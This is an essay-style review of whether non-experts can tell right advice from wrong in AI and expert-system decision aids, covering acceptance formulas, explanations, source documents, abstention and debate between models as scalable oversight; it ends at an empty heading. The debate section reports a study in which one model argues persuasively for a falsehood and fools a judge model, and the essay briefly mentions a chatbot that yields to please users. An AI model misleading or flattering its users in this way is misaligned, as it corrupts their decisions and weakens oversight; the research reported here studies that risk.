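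On a different task, participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) also had trouble telling right advice from wrong. The advice was right in 75 percent of trials. Participants rejected right advice in 20.8 percent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 percent. They therefore accepted about 72 percent of the right advice and 61 percent of the wrong, again a gap of about 11 points. When they overrode the system, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

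The mammogram experiment is better evidence that experience can help users tell right advice from wrong. The very experienced radiologists did at least as well as the others with right suggestions and much better with wrong ones, which caution alone would not explain. They presumably had more reliable answers of their own, an advantage the young tutors lacked. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading advice also lowered performance less among professionals in dermatology (7 points) than among non-experts in an art task (17 points), although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

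Whether caution without better judgment is useful depends on how often the system is right. Non-tutors were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than tutors on questions with right labels and 9.5 points less accurate on those with wrong labels. If neither group changed its behavior, non-tutors would be more accurate overall whenever more than about 57 percent of the labels were right. People might become more suspicious of a system that was wrong more often than that, but novices would first have to notice its errors.

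## When to accept, reject or check advice

A user can follow all of an expert system's advice, ignore all of it, or judge each piece separately. Judging each piece can give worse results than following all of it. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989) showed why with a short probability calculation in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*

### The cost of second-guessing

Their example has a system that is right 70 percent of the time and a user who, working alone, is right 60 percent of the time. The user reads the advice, thinks it over and accepts it half the time. After rejecting it, the user must solve the problem in whatever time is left, and is then right only 40 percent of the time. Four quantities determine how often the user ends up with the right answer:

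- *p*, the system's accuracy;
- *h*, the chance that the user accepts right advice;
- *f*, the chance that the user accepts wrong advice;
- *u*, the user's accuracy after rejecting advice.

The joint accuracy is

*ph* + *u*[*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The first term covers right advice that the user accepts. The square brackets contain the share of problems on which the user rejects the advice, whether it was right or wrong. If the user can't tell right advice from wrong and accepts half of each, the result is 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.55. This is better than the 0.4 the user would score alone, but worse than the 0.7 from accepting everything. When *h* and *f* are equal, the formula is a weighted average of *p* and *u*, so accepting some advice at random can never beat the better of accepting all of it and rejecting all of it.

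If the user accepts 70 percent of right advice and 30 percent of wrong advice, the joint accuracy rises to 0.66. This is higher than the user's 0.60 alone but lower than the 0.70 from always accepting.

Lehner and colleagues thought designers should assume that users cannot tell right advice from wrong unless there are strong reasons to expect that they can. If users could, they argued, the weaker problem solver would be outperforming the stronger one before even starting on the problem. This argument goes too far, because their own second user tells right advice from wrong moderately well and still does worse than the system. Users may also recognize an implausible answer without being able to work out the right one.

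### When filtering beats accepting everything

Lehner and colleagues did not write out the condition for filtering to beat always accepting, but it follows from their formula. Rejecting wrong advice helps only if the user then finds the right answer, which happens on a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*u* of all problems. Rejecting right advice does harm only if the user then gets the problem wrong, which happens on a share *p*(1 − *h*)(1 − *u*). Filtering pays if the first share is larger, or, rearranged, if

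(1 − *f*)/(1 − *h*) > [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *u*)/*u*]

The left side is the user's probability of rejecting wrong advice divided by their probability of rejecting right advice. In the example it is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, but it would have to exceed 3.5 for rejecting advice to help. Out of 1,000 problems, the user rejects 210 wrong answers and replaces 84 of them with right ones. The user also rejects 210 right answers and gets 126 of those problems wrong, so the net loss is 42 right answers.

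The table gives the threshold for other values of *p* and *u*.

| System's accuracy (*p*) | *u* = 0.6 | *u* = 0.4 | *u* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 11 |
| 0.70 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 21 |
| 0.90 | 6 | 13.5 | 81 |

The better a system is, the harder it is for users to improve on its results by rejecting some of its advice, because there are fewer wrong answers to catch and more right ones to reject by mistake. Weaker users also gain less from rejecting wrong advice because they are less likely to find the right answer themselves. If a user solves only 10% of problems unaided (*u* = 0.1), correctly rejecting ten wrong answers yields only about one right answer. Novices therefore gain little from spotting wrong advice if they have to solve the problem themselves, and they also tend to be bad at spotting it.

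With a yes-or-no question, rejecting the advice means giving the opposite answer, so *u* drops out and the threshold is *p*/(1 − *p*). GPT-4's labels were right 80 percent of the time in the tutoring experiment, so the threshold was 4. The non-tutors who saw only the labels reached 1.8, and the tutors reached 1.7.

Doctors also have trouble meeting this standard. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) examines yes-or-no decisions in which a person answers alone, sees the system's answer and then decides. When the system is more accurate than the person, and the person always keeps an answer the system agrees with, the final decisions are more accurate than the system's only if the person's overrides correct more errors than they introduce. The system was more accurate than the doctors in four of the seven clinical datasets, and in all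 four the final decisions were less accurate than the system's. Radiologists reading knee scans, for example, kept a right answer against wrong advice 202 times and a wrong answer against right advice 238 times. In the other three datasets, the doctors were slightly more accurate than the system, and their final decisions were more accurate than both the system's answers and their own initial ones.

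Campagner and colleagues suspect a "dominance trap", in which a strong system discourages people from correcting it. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear even if people judged advice just as well, because a stronger system makes fewer errors for them to correct. Also, five of the datasets came from simulated AI systems.

The pattern holds on average across a much larger body of research. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small human audits, and the results varied widely between experiments. But an earlier, more conventional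 review by the same researchers, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), found the same two results. It also found that combinations gained when the people were better than the AI and lost when the AI was better, as we would expect from the condition.

### Shared errors

The formula assumes that the user's accuracy after rejecting advice is the same whether the advice was right or wrong. This assumption fails if the same problems are hard for both the user and the system. Lehner and colleagues considered the extreme case, in which the system correctly solves every problem that the user would solve correctly. Whenever the system's advice is wrong, the user's own answer is also wrong, so rejecting the advice never helps.

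They calculated a joint accuracy of 0.67 for shared errors, compared it with 0.68 for independent errors, and concluded that the effect was small. The comparison is faulty because the 0.68 comes from a different example, in which the system is right only 55 percent of the time. They had also raised the user's accuracy after a rejection from 0.4 to an average of 0.6. With 0.6 throughout, joint accuracy is 0.742 for independent errors and 0.67 for shared errors. This loss of seven percentage points changes the decision. Always accepting gives 0.70, so the user should filter the advice if errors are independent and accept all of it if they are shared.

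Shared errors also lower the best result a user could achieve by choosing between the system's answer and their own. If the system is right 70 percent of the time and the user 60 percent, independently, at least one of them is right on 88 percent of problems. If the user is right only where the system is, that figure falls to 70 percent, and even perfect filtering would do no better than accepting all the system's advice. Real cases presumably lie between these extremes. GPT-4 and the people in the tutoring experiment, for example, shared some but not all of their errors.

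*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a user who gives advice exactly the weight it deserves. Overlap between the user's knowledge and the AI's makes the advice less valuable to such a user, but never harmful, since the user can always give it no weight. The losses in Lehner and colleagues' first example therefore come from what the user does with the advice, including the time spent considering it.

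Users can also judge their own ability instead of the advice. In another of Lehner and colleagues' examples, users ignore the system when they think they can solve the problem themselves, and otherwise accept its recommendation. If they predict their own success or failure correctly 70 percent of the time, and deciding takes no time, the joint accuracy is again 0.742, because exchanging the two accuracies in the formula leaves the result unchanged. So knowing one's own limits can be worth as much as knowing the system's, and it may be easier for a novice. Most people know, for example, that they can't read an X-ray. But novices who know they can't solve any of the problems will accept all the advice.

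### Sensitivity and criterion

The chances *h* and *f* both depend on how cautious the user is and how well the user can tell right advice from wrong. Woods pointed out in 1985 that signal detection theory can separate these two influences.

Suppose each piece of advice gives the user an impression of how sound it is. Right advice seems sounder on average, but some wrong advice seems sounder than some right advice. Sensitivity (*d′*) is the difference between the average impressions of right and wrong advice, in standard deviations. The response criterion is how sound advice must seem before the user accepts it. If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, *d′* equals *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a proportion to the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. A user who accepts 70 percent of right advice (*h*) and 30 percent of wrong advice (*f*) has a *d′*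 of 1.05.

The same calculation for the pooled answers in the tutoring experiment gives a *d′* of 0.41 for the tutors and 0.42 for the non-tutors. In these terms, the groups differed mainly in their criterion.

A user with modest sensitivity can still outperform the system by choosing a better criterion. In the original example, rejecting advice improves accuracy only if the impression it makes is more than 3.5 times as likely to come from wrong advice as from right advice. A user with a *d′* of 1.05 who followed this rule would accept 96 percent of right advice and 75 percent of wrong advice. Joint accuracy would be 0.71 instead of 0.66, just above the 0.70 from always accepting. If *u* fell to 0.1, the impression would have to be more than 21 times as likely to come from wrong advice. The user would then reject fewer than one in a hundred wrong answers, which is almost the same as accepting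 everything.

A novice who wants as many right answers as possible, and has nobody else to ask, should usually follow a good system unless something is plainly wrong. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) reaches a similar rule. The proof assumes that the person and the system both state well-calibrated probabilities, so that whatever either calls 80 percent likely happens 80 percent of the time. Any fixed rule for turning these probabilities into yes-or-no answers will then, in some situations, do worse than either party alone, unless it essentially always defers to the same one. This includes the rule of going with whichever is more confident. If one party decides by default, the other can still safely override mistakes it is certain about. Novices who feel certain but are wrong don't meet the calibration assumption.

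People who already have an answer seem to set too strict a criterion for accepting advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. When the AI disagreed with people's first answers, they switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time when it was right, compared with 20 percent when it was wrong. The AI was right in 77 percent of all cases, so most of these people would have gained by switching more often. This is consistent with the experiments in which people accepted most of the wrong advice they received, because many of those users had no firm answer of their own.

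### When one error costs more than another

All of these calculations count every wrong answer as equally bad. An example shows how much that can matter. Suppose a system tells 1,000 people with headaches that they can stay at home. The advice is right for 990 of them, but the other ten have bleeding around the brain. If all 1,000 judge the advice for themselves, eight of the ten with bleeding see a doctor, and so do 198 of the 990 who don't need to. Assume that the doctor always recognizes the bleeding, and that missing a case does as much harm as 200 unnecessary visits.

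| Policy | Right decisions | Visits to a doctor | Missed cases | Total cost, in visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone accepts the advice | 990 | 0 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Users judge for themselves | 800 | 206 | 2 | 606 |
| Everyone sees a doctor | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Accepting all advice gives by far the most right decisions, but it is also the most expensive policy. The best choice depends on how many doctor visits a missed case is judged to equal. If the figure is below about 26, everyone should accept the advice. Between 26 and 397, users should judge the advice for themselves. Above 397, which may well be a reasonable figure when the patient could die, everyone should see a doctor.

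Signal detection theory accounts for the losses from wrong decisions by adjusting the criterion. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best criterion depends on how common the thing to be detected is, on sensitivity, and on the ratio of losses to gains. A novice may know none of these. The people with headaches would need to know that they might have bleeding around the brain before they could weigh that risk against the inconvenience of a visit. Whoever offers the system is usually better able to weigh such risks, and can decide in advance which complaints always go to a doctor.

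### Accuracy that varies, and referral

A system's accuracy can also vary widely between kinds of problem. Suppose two thirds of problems are common, and the system is right on 95 percent of those but only 20 percent of the unusual ones, which makes it right 70 percent of the time overall. A user who is right 40 percent of the time on both kinds should then accept all its advice on common problems and reject all of it on unusual ones, for a joint accuracy of 77 percent. The user only has to tell which kind of problem it is, not judge individual answers. But a novice may not recognize an unusual problem, and is probably less accurate on those problems too.

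Users who doubt the advice can also refer the case to an expert rather than solve it themselves. The expert's accuracy then replaces *u* in the formula. If the expert is right 90 percent of the time, whatever the system's answer was, the threshold in the original example falls from 3.5 to 0.26. When the threshold is below 1, even referring cases at random would raise accuracy. Referring every case would raise it most, to 0.90, but would make the system unnecessary.

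The user's judgment now helps decide which cases to refer to the expert. Users who accept 70 percent of right advice and 30 percent of wrong advice would refer 42 percent of cases, and joint accuracy would be 0.87, compared with 0.78 if the same number were referred at random. The same users made things worse when they overruled the system themselves, so novices who shouldn't reject advice on their own judgment can still use their doubts to decide when to ask someone else.

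Berger and colleagues tested a form of referral in which nobody has to judge advice. A person and the AI answer separately, and a second person, who also works without seeing the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. When they recombined the decisions in their ten datasets, this method was 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points more accurate than always showing people the AI's advice. The people who were least accurate alone gained the most. But the second person had to step in on 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, and had to be reasonably good at the task, so a second novice is a poor substitute for an expert. On fake hotel reviews, which people working alone detected barely better than chance, the method did worse than some versions of AI advice with explanations.

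## Whether explanations, warnings and second opinions can replace experience

Designers have tried several ways of helping users who cannot judge advice from their own experience. A system can explain its reasoning, show its sources, state how confident it is, withhold advice when it is unsure, or make users commit to an answer before they see the advice. Users can also learn how the system works or ask a second adviser. Any of these may change how much advice people accept, but they make up for missing experience only if they help users tell correct advice from wrong advice. Many of the trials of these methods did not measure that ability.

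### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanations began as a tool for its programmers. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that Shortliffe added a command called RULE to help him find faults. It displayed the LISP code for the rule behind the current question. The team then translated the rules into English so that physicians could read them too, and Randy Davis turned RULE into WHY and added HOW. WHY traces the chain of reasoning up from a question to the goal it serves, and HOW traces it down from a conclusion to the evidence for it.

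*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a MYCIN consultation about a bacterium from a blood culture. Question 15 asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The user typed WHY, and MYCIN displayed a rule with four conditions. Three had "already been established": the organism was gram-negative, it was rod-shaped, and it could grow with or without oxygen. The fourth was that the patient had caught the infection outside the hospital. If that was also true, there was strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. A second WHY showed that MYCIN would use the family to identify the organism.

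The user then asked HOW the program had established two of the conditions. For the oxygen condition, MYCIN cited another rule. For the gram stain, its response was "You said so [question 11]."

Suppose the user had misread the stain and the organism was gram-positive. The first display would have been identical, including the words "already been established", and every later step would have followed correctly from the false answer. A bacteriologist might notice that the conclusion didn't fit the patient. A novice who traced the reasoning back to question 11 would find their own answer, and would probably still believe it. HOW is more useful for slips, because a user who typed the wrong word may notice it when they see it again.

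Novices cannot easily check the rules either. Wallis and Shortliffe point out in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* that MYCIN's rules often left out causes that experts know. When a user asked about treating a *Pseudomonas* infection of the blood with carbenicillin, the program recommended combining it with one of three other antibiotics but did not mention that the drugs work better together. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* argues more generally that such rules condense a model of the disease, and that only this model can support them.

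Wallis and Shortliffe built a prototype that fitted its explanations to the user. They rated each concept in a causal chain for complexity, and users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program normally mentioned only concepts at the user's level or up to two points above it. When a user at level 3 asked how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones, the program explained that the gland raises calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If the user asked for more detail, the program added the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. A beginner could have followed a false explanation as easily as this one.

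In *Explanation and dialogue*, Gilbert (1989) concluded that traces of a system's reasoning helped engineers repair it but had limited value for most users, who would also need to know the rules behind them. He added that people mostly ask for an explanation when they can't account for an answer themselves. If so, a novice has little reason to ask about a wrong answer that sounds plausible.

### Do explanations improve judgment?

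MYCIN's developers eventually listed five reasons for explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Ye and Johnson (1995) tested acceptance in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*. They showed 20 practising auditors the conclusions of a simulated expert system with three kinds of explanation. A trace listed the reasoning steps, a justification gave grounds for them, and a strategy explanation described the overall approach. Explanations made the conclusions more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications had the largest effect.

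The auditors were not novices, and the experiment measured how their beliefs changed, not whether the beliefs became more accurate. Ye and Johnson expected the result to hold in other fields where nobody can readily verify a judgment. A persuasive explanation of a wrong answer can also do the most harm in those fields.

Novices may need less persuading than experts. *The differential use and effect of knowledge-based system explanations*, by Arnold, Herbert and colleagues, compared the two groups. Schaffer and colleagues report that novices in this research were much more likely to follow recommendations, while experts wanted a strong argument based on knowledge of the field.

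In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, Schaffer and colleagues (2019) had participants play a game in which three diners repeatedly split a restaurant bill. Ordering lobster earns the most points in any single round, but the other diners may respond by ordering lobster too, which leaves everyone worse off. An assistant called the Dining Guru recommended either lobster or a hot dog. In half of the conditions, it also showed a bar chart of the points each choice was expected to earn.

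The chart had no overall effect on how often people followed the advice. Only the quarter of participants who claimed the least familiarity with such games followed it more often, about 40 percent of the time instead of 30. This was sensible, because the Guru made the best choice 78 percent of the time without errors and 60 percent in its worst version, compared with 59 percent for participants. But the analysis showed no sign that the chart protected people from a faulty Guru.

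Among people who claimed the most familiarity, those who saw the chart tracked the other diners' behaviour less accurately than those who didn't. People who claimed more familiarity also tended to score lower on a test of the game's rules and strategy. A program that asks users to rate their own expertise, as Wallis and Shortliffe's did, may therefore choose the wrong explanation for many of them.

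### Showing the evidence

An explanation shows users why the system reached its answer, whereas a source document lets them check the answer against something outside the system. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave people both. Each of 208 non-experts saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. With each claim, they saw a language model's verdict of true or false and a percentage for its certainty. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could open two documents on each claim, and then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research.

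A third of the participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, and another third saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain. The rest saw only a restatement of the verdict and the percentage.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37 points |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 37 points |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39 points |

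The explanations made no reliable difference. All three groups were far better at telling right advice from wrong than the people in the tutoring experiment, where the gap was 11 to 13 points. The most likely reason is the documents, which participants reported using in 68 percent of decisions. Only three people never opened one. But Warren and colleagues offered the documents to everybody, so there was no comparison group without them. Participants could also reject a verdict without supplying a better one, which may also have helped.

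Participants seem to have read explanations in place of some of the documents. Among those who received no explanation, 83 percent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 percent in the two groups that received one. But some participants found mistakes by comparing the explanations with the documents.

Participants could use these documents with little effort. The researchers had selected them for relevance and told participants to treat them as reasonably reliable. They had also removed the names of the sources, and some participants tried to guess which documents to trust, often by whether they contained statistics. A chatbot's user normally has to follow a link to read a source, and only 10 to 28 percent of people did so in earlier studies cited by Warren and colleagues. Medical advice is also harder to check than a claim about windmills, which a document can settle directly, because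 a medical guideline still has to be applied to a patient whom the user may have described wrongly.

### Knowing how the system works

Users may not need to understand the subject if they understand the expert system. In *Cognitive Factors in User/Expert-System Interaction*, Lehner and Zirk (1987) found that even a rudimentary understanding of how an expert system worked improved people's performance with it. This is encouraging for novices, who can learn the outline of a program much faster than a subject such as medicine.

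Users who know what a program does with their answers may perform better without being better at detecting wrong advice, because they may also describe the problem more accurately and so receive better advice. The restaurant game offers some evidence on detection. In one version, players had to estimate how the other diners would respond and enter the figures before the Guru gave any advice. These players followed an error-prone Guru less often than an accurate one, but players with the automatic version did not. Entering their estimates probably let players see when the recommendation didn't fit the figures.

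Chatbot users have no rules to learn, but they can learn the chatbot's tendencies, such as giving advice before asking enough questions. They still have to recognize when this knowledge is relevant.

### Warnings and withheld advice

A confidence score is the simplest warning. In the fact-checking experiment, people used 63 percent of verdicts when the model's stated certainty was above 50 percent and 47 percent when it was below. Warren and colleagues had made half of the verdicts wrong at both levels, so relying on the score didn't help. Such a score can help novices if it is higher for answers that are more likely to be right, but they can't check this from a single answer. Warren and colleagues also cite earlier research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to accept wrong answers.

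A system can also abstain, meaning that it withholds doubtful advice. The user then doesn't have to recognize that advice as wrong, but does need another way to solve the problem. Suppose a system is right 70 percent of the time overall but only 20 percent of the time on the hardest fifth of problems, and it abstains on those. If a novice accepts all the remaining advice and solves 10 percent of the hard problems alone, overall accuracy falls from 70 to 68 percent. If the novice instead takes the hard problems to an expert who is right 90 percent of the time, it rises to 84 percent.

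Abstention may also change how people respond to the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance. They chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. One group always received advice. The other had been told that the AI would advise when its input was judged beneficial, and on two decisions, which the researchers had picked at random, it displayed only "No advice available".

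On the last two decisions, everyone received a recommendation for a good option that they had not chosen. The 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest switched to it 53 percent of the time if the AI had sometimes withheld advice, and 38 percent if it had always advised. Among the other 340, the rate was 68 percent if the AI had sometimes withheld advice and 73 percent if it had not, a difference that may be due to chance.

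The self-described experts also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, while the others reported no change. Constant advice seems to have tired the self-described experts. When they received it, their acceptance of advice on questions they had first answered badly fell from 57 to 41 percent over the session, but there was no such fall in the abstention group. People's self-rated skill predicted the effect, but their actual performance did not.

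This result is discouraging for novices, but limited. Withholding advice did not make them more receptive to good advice later, and may have made them slightly less receptive. All the advice was sound, so the experiment did not test whether abstention helps people reject wrong advice. The AI also abstained at random, so users could not tell from its abstentions which problems were difficult.

### Answering before seeing the advice

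Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can accept a system's advice, for instance by requiring them to answer first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several such designs with 199 people who were altering meals to reduce carbohydrates. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that most reduced their acceptance of wrong advice. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the designs.

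A user's own answer is a useful check on advice only if it is reasonably likely to be right. In the finance experiment, all participants answered before seeing the recommendation, and the less confident ones still switched to the recommended option about 70 percent of the time. Some of them already had an equally good answer. Confident people can make the opposite mistake. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, participants who were sure of their first answer usually kept it even when the AI's answer was right.

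Answering first does leave a record of where the user and the system disagree, and a novice can take those cases to an expert.

### Two experts who disagree

A novice who asks for a second opinion may get a different answer and then have to choose between them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) examined this problem in *Experts*. The novice cannot judge the question directly, so Goldman looked for evidence about which expert deserves more trust. He described five sources:

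1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
2. agreement from other experts;
3. assessments of the two experts by people qualified to judge them, including academic degrees and other credentials;
4. signs of interests or biases that might affect their answers;
5. their records of being right in the past.

Novices have trouble judging experts' arguments, because often only an expert can assess the premises. Goldman thought a novice could still notice indirect signs, such as whether one expert answers the other's objections. But a quick, smooth reply may reflect practice at debating more than knowledge, and a chatbot can produce one for either side.

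Agreement between advisers is evidence that they are right only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so their agreement adds no support to his claims. Two chatbots trained on much the same text may be less independent than they appear. Quiz players in Gor and colleagues' tournaments gave up correct answers more often when two AI systems agreed on a wrong one.

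Agreement between two advisers is stronger evidence when they make their mistakes independently. If each answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, they agree 58 percent of the time, and their shared answer is then right 84 percent of the time (0.49/0.58). If the second adviser copies the first, their shared answer is right only 70 percent of the time.

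When two independent advisers of equal accuracy disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the novice has no basis for choosing between them. The disagreement can still show which cases to refer to an expert. The second adviser agrees with 70 percent of the first one's right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones, the same rates as the moderately discriminating user in the earlier examples. A novice who cannot tell right advice from wrong, but takes every disagreement to an expert who is right 90 percent of the time, would therefore reach the same joint accuracy as that user, 87 percent.

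Chatbots also have credentials and assessments, mostly test scores, but the Oxford study showed that these can be poor predictors of what a novice will get from a conversation. A chatbot that gives way whenever the user objects resembles an adviser with an interest in pleasing. Goldman thought past records might be the novice's best evidence, since a layman can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse on the day. The quiz players got better at choosing between two disagreeing systems by judging their past answers, but they learned the right answer after every question.

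### Debates between models

Debate is a more organized form of second opinion, in which two advisers argue for different answers and a less informed judge decides between them. Researchers have tested it as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that the judge had not read. The models could quote from the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate and 60 percent of the time without any help.

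That comparison does not show whether two advisers are better than one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using human debaters. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after hearing a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

Debate has also helped people who already held strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. They were about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from one. People with mainstream beliefs improved more than sceptics.

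Other experiments have been less favourable. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that used arguments written by people. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), Agarwal and Khanna had one model give a correct answer and another argue vigorously for a falsehood. The model acting as judge often chose the falsehood, and with high confidence.

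*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debates between strong language models, with weaker models as judges. Debate clearly beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information. Novices are often closer to the second situation, because they have all the facts of the case but lack the knowledge to interpret them. For example, a person with a headache can read a genuine quotation from a medical textbook without knowing whether it applies. Debate might still help if one side pointed out that nobody had asked how suddenly the pain began.

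### Which aids have the best evidence

Ranked by the evidence that they help non-experts tell right advice from wrong, the aids come out roughly as follows:

1. **Debate with quotations the judge can check.** Several experiments with human judges measured correct answers, and most found a gain. The judges usually lacked a text, not training in a subject.
2. **Answering first.** It reduced acceptance of wrong advice in a controlled experiment with ordinary people, but some of that may be general caution.
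3. **Source documents beside the advice.** People who had them discriminated well, but a trial needs a group without documents to show that they were the cause.
4. **Knowledge of how the system works.** Lehner and Zirk's result is promising but old, and it concerns overall performance.
5. **Confidence scores and abstention.** Both changed how much advice people accepted. Their value depends mainly on whether the system can identify its own doubtful answers, which these two experiments did not test.
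6. **Explanations of the reasoning.** They come last because the experiments with non-experts looked for a benefit and didn't find one. In the restaurant game they persuaded the people who claimed to know least, and in the fact-checking experiment they left discrimination unchanged.

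## Why results teach novices little about the advice

For some problems, a user who can't judge advice beforehand can judge it well by following it and seeing what happens. If a chatbot explains how to clear a paper jam and the printer then starts, the explanation was probably right. Following the advice is a much weaker test for an illness that usually clears up by itself.

### Right advice with bad results, and the reverse

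Advice is right if it was the best anyone could give on the facts available, including facts that a competent adviser would have asked for. Whether it leads to a good result is a separate matter. A sore calf after a long drive can illustrate all four combinations:

- Right advice, good result: the chatbot asks about travel and sends the user to a doctor, who finds a blood clot and treats it.
- Right advice, bad result: the doctor treats the clot, but the drug causes serious bleeding.
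- Wrong advice, good result: the chatbot recommends rest without asking about travel. The user has only strained a muscle and recovers within a week.
- Wrong advice, bad result: the chatbot recommends rest, and a clot travels to the user's lungs.

The user with the strained muscle will probably trust the chatbot more next time, even though its advice was careless, while the user with the bleeding may never consult it again despite getting good advice.

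### How much one result should change a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a result should change a user's confidence in the advice. In an invented example, suppose a user thinks there is a 70 percent chance that some medical advice is right. Ninety percent of people recover after right advice, and 75 percent recover after wrong advice because most would have recovered anyway. Among 1,000 such users, the results would be as follows.

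| | Recover | Do not recover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice was right | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Advice was wrong | 225 | 75 | 300 |
| Total | 855 | 145 | 1,000 |

Of the 855 people who recover, 630 had the right advice, so one recovery should raise the user's belief that the advice is right from 70 percent to only 74 percent. Of the 145 who don't recover, 70 had the right advice, so one failure should lower that belief to 48 percent. A failure is stronger evidence than a recovery, but after one failure the advice is still almost as likely to be right as wrong.

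A recovery multiplies the odds that the advice was right by 0.90/0.75, or 1.2, and a failure multiplies them by 0.10/0.25, or 0.4. Suppose that right instructions clear the paper jam 90 percent of the time and wrong ones 10 percent. A success then multiplies the odds by nine and raises the same 70 percent belief to 95 percent. Novices can therefore learn from results when wrong advice usually fails.

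A novice who judges a system by its results can need many consultations to learn how reliable it is. Suppose a user has one of two systems and doesn't know which. One is right 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. With the recovery rates from the medical example, 88.5 percent of the better system's users recover, compared with 82.5 percent of the other's. A user who has the better system, and starts out thinking the two equally likely, would need more than 200 results on average to become 95 percent sure of having it. If the user could find out each time whether the advice had been right, about nine consultations would be enough.

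### Judging decisions by how they turn out

People tend to give results too much weight, even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 to 3. In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead with the operation.

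The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The risk was 8 percent in both versions, and they were told to rate the quality of the thinking. Each student saw both versions, well apart in the list, and many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, so the design probably understated the bias. Even so, students rated the successful version higher in 44 percent of matched pairs and the unsuccessful one higher in 9 percent.

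*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the decision higher when the operation succeeded than when it failed, a large gap of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. The gap was still 0.64 among those who said that outcomes should not count.

Baron and Hershey thought that people should sometimes take outcomes into account. Their students, however, knew everything the physician knew, so they learned nothing new about his decision from the death. Someone who can't see an adviser's reasons, such as a novice consulting a chatbot, may fairly treat a bad result as some evidence of bad advice, and a series of results can show how often a type of decision works out. The mistake is to change one's mind much more than a calculation like the one above would justify.

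Experience may reduce the bias. Liaw, Welsh and colleagues surveyed 181 doctors and medical students for *Individual Differences, Expertise and Outcome Bias in Medical Decision Making* (2019). Some questions were about a friend who turns down a guaranteed $10 to bet on a coin toss. On these, students averaged 1.8 on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 12 (maximum bias), while attending physicians (senior, fully trained doctors) averaged 0.6. On medical questions, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. Those questions were also a weaker test because they compared different patients having different operations. Liaw and colleagues suggest that senior doctors may have learned to discount luck, or may be more reluctant to change their first judgment.

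### What a novice cannot see in a result

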